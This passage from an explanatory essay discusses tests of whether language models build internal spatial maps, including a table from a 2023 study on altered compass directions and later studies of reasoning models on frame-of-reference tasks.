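Another useful test, recommended by Barenholtz, is to use misleading place names. A model may have memorised facts about a real example such as Moscow in Idaho, but not about an invented "New Oslo" on the coast of Kenya. The question would have to ask for more than the country, since the model could get that by association from the word "Kenya" in the prompt. For instance, the prompt could give the town's distance and direction from Nairobi and ask whether it lies north or south of Mombasa.

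Answers to different questions should also be consistent if they come from one map. A single position for Naples should determine its direction from Rome, its distance from Athens and roughly when the sun rises there. Moving the activation that encodes this position should change all these answers consistently. If only the answer about direction changed, the model would probably be using separate mechanisms for separate questions. Even without an intervention, if a model's answers place A north of B, B north of C and C north of A, they can't all come from one map.

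### Changing what north means

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran a related test on four models of the time. In each prompt, they described a room with three objects in different compass directions, specified which way each direction pointed, and asked for the objects' coordinates. In the usual version, east was (1, 0) and north was (0, −1), because vertical coordinates increase downwards in much graphics software. In the altered versions, they swapped, rotated or shuffled the directions.

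The table shows the percentage of 100 rooms in which a model placed all three objects correctly when told to think step by step. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

| Directions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98 | 82 | 85 | 84 |
| North and south swapped | 71 | 66 | 50 | 95 |
| East and west swapped | 23 | 36 | 71 | 80 |
| Rotated by 90° | 24 | 27 | 30 | 38 |
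| Rotated by 180° | 9 | 29 | 49 | 91 |
| Rotated by 270° | 13 | 22 | 11 | 38 |
| Shuffled at random | 13 | 22 | 39 | 54 |

GPT-4 scored best with the usual directions but had some of the worst scores with altered ones. It stated the new directions correctly every time the prompt asked for them, so it hadn't simply misread the rules. After a half turn it scored 9%, which is below chance and suggests that it often went back to the usual directions. PaLM-2 did well when directions were reversed but badly with quarter turns, which make north–south horizontal and east–west vertical.

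Swapping north and south usually did the least damage. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because some programming libraries have a vertical axis that points up, so the models had probably seen both conventions. From all 11 of their tasks, which also included arithmetic and chess, they conclude that models combine some general reasoning with procedures tied to familiar conditions.

These results only appear to conflict with those of Patel and Pavlick. GPT-3 handled rotated directions in their study, but its prompts included examples from the rotated world, while Wu and colleagues gave only the rule.

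The direction test is also limited evidence about whether a model has an internal map. A model could pass without one by replacing each direction word with the numbers in the prompt. It could also fail despite having one, just as a person who knows a city well might get lost if north were suddenly called west. Wu and colleagues accept that people might also do worse on such tasks with little time, but expect them to adapt when they can reason and revise.

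### What newer models do

Those four models are now obsolete, and later studies have mixed results. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested models on ordinary compass questions. The four best were all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's o1 stood out. None was completely reliable, and none fully handled changes in grammatical person or in how the traveller moved, although neither should affect a compass direction. Most of the models scored at least 90% on an earlier, smaller set of questions.

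*Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) is closer to the 2023 test because it makes models change their frame of reference. Most models made only occasional errors when they moved across a grid by compass directions, but they did worse when the instructions were relative to the way they were facing, such as "turn left". Smaller models mixed up the axes. Larger ones often worked out the new heading correctly but reverted to the standard grid in the next step. The paper attributes this partly to how often the standard orientation appears in training data and partly to the difficulty of updating the frame.

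Models can also fail altered tasks because the questions are ambiguous. The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun of a well-known test that adds irrelevant details to maths problems. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 still did much worse on the altered problems, but the drop shrank drastically once the author removed problems in which the added detail could reasonably have mattered. This objection applies less to the altered directions, because the prompt defines them explicitly.

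In some of the programming problems in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the model only has to apply a stated change and work out the result. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at these. In others, the model first has to infer a hidden value from what happened, and then work out what would have happened under different conditions. The same models scored below half on those. The altered compass is the easier kind of problem, since the prompt states the new rule and there is no hidden value to infer. If a newer model did well on it, that would therefore be little evidence that the model can infer an unseen state of the world.

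A reasoning model may also keep part of its map in the text it writes, where a probe on the name of a place would not find it. If it writes "I am now facing west", it can read that sentence again at the next step, so it doesn't have to keep its heading in the activations alone.
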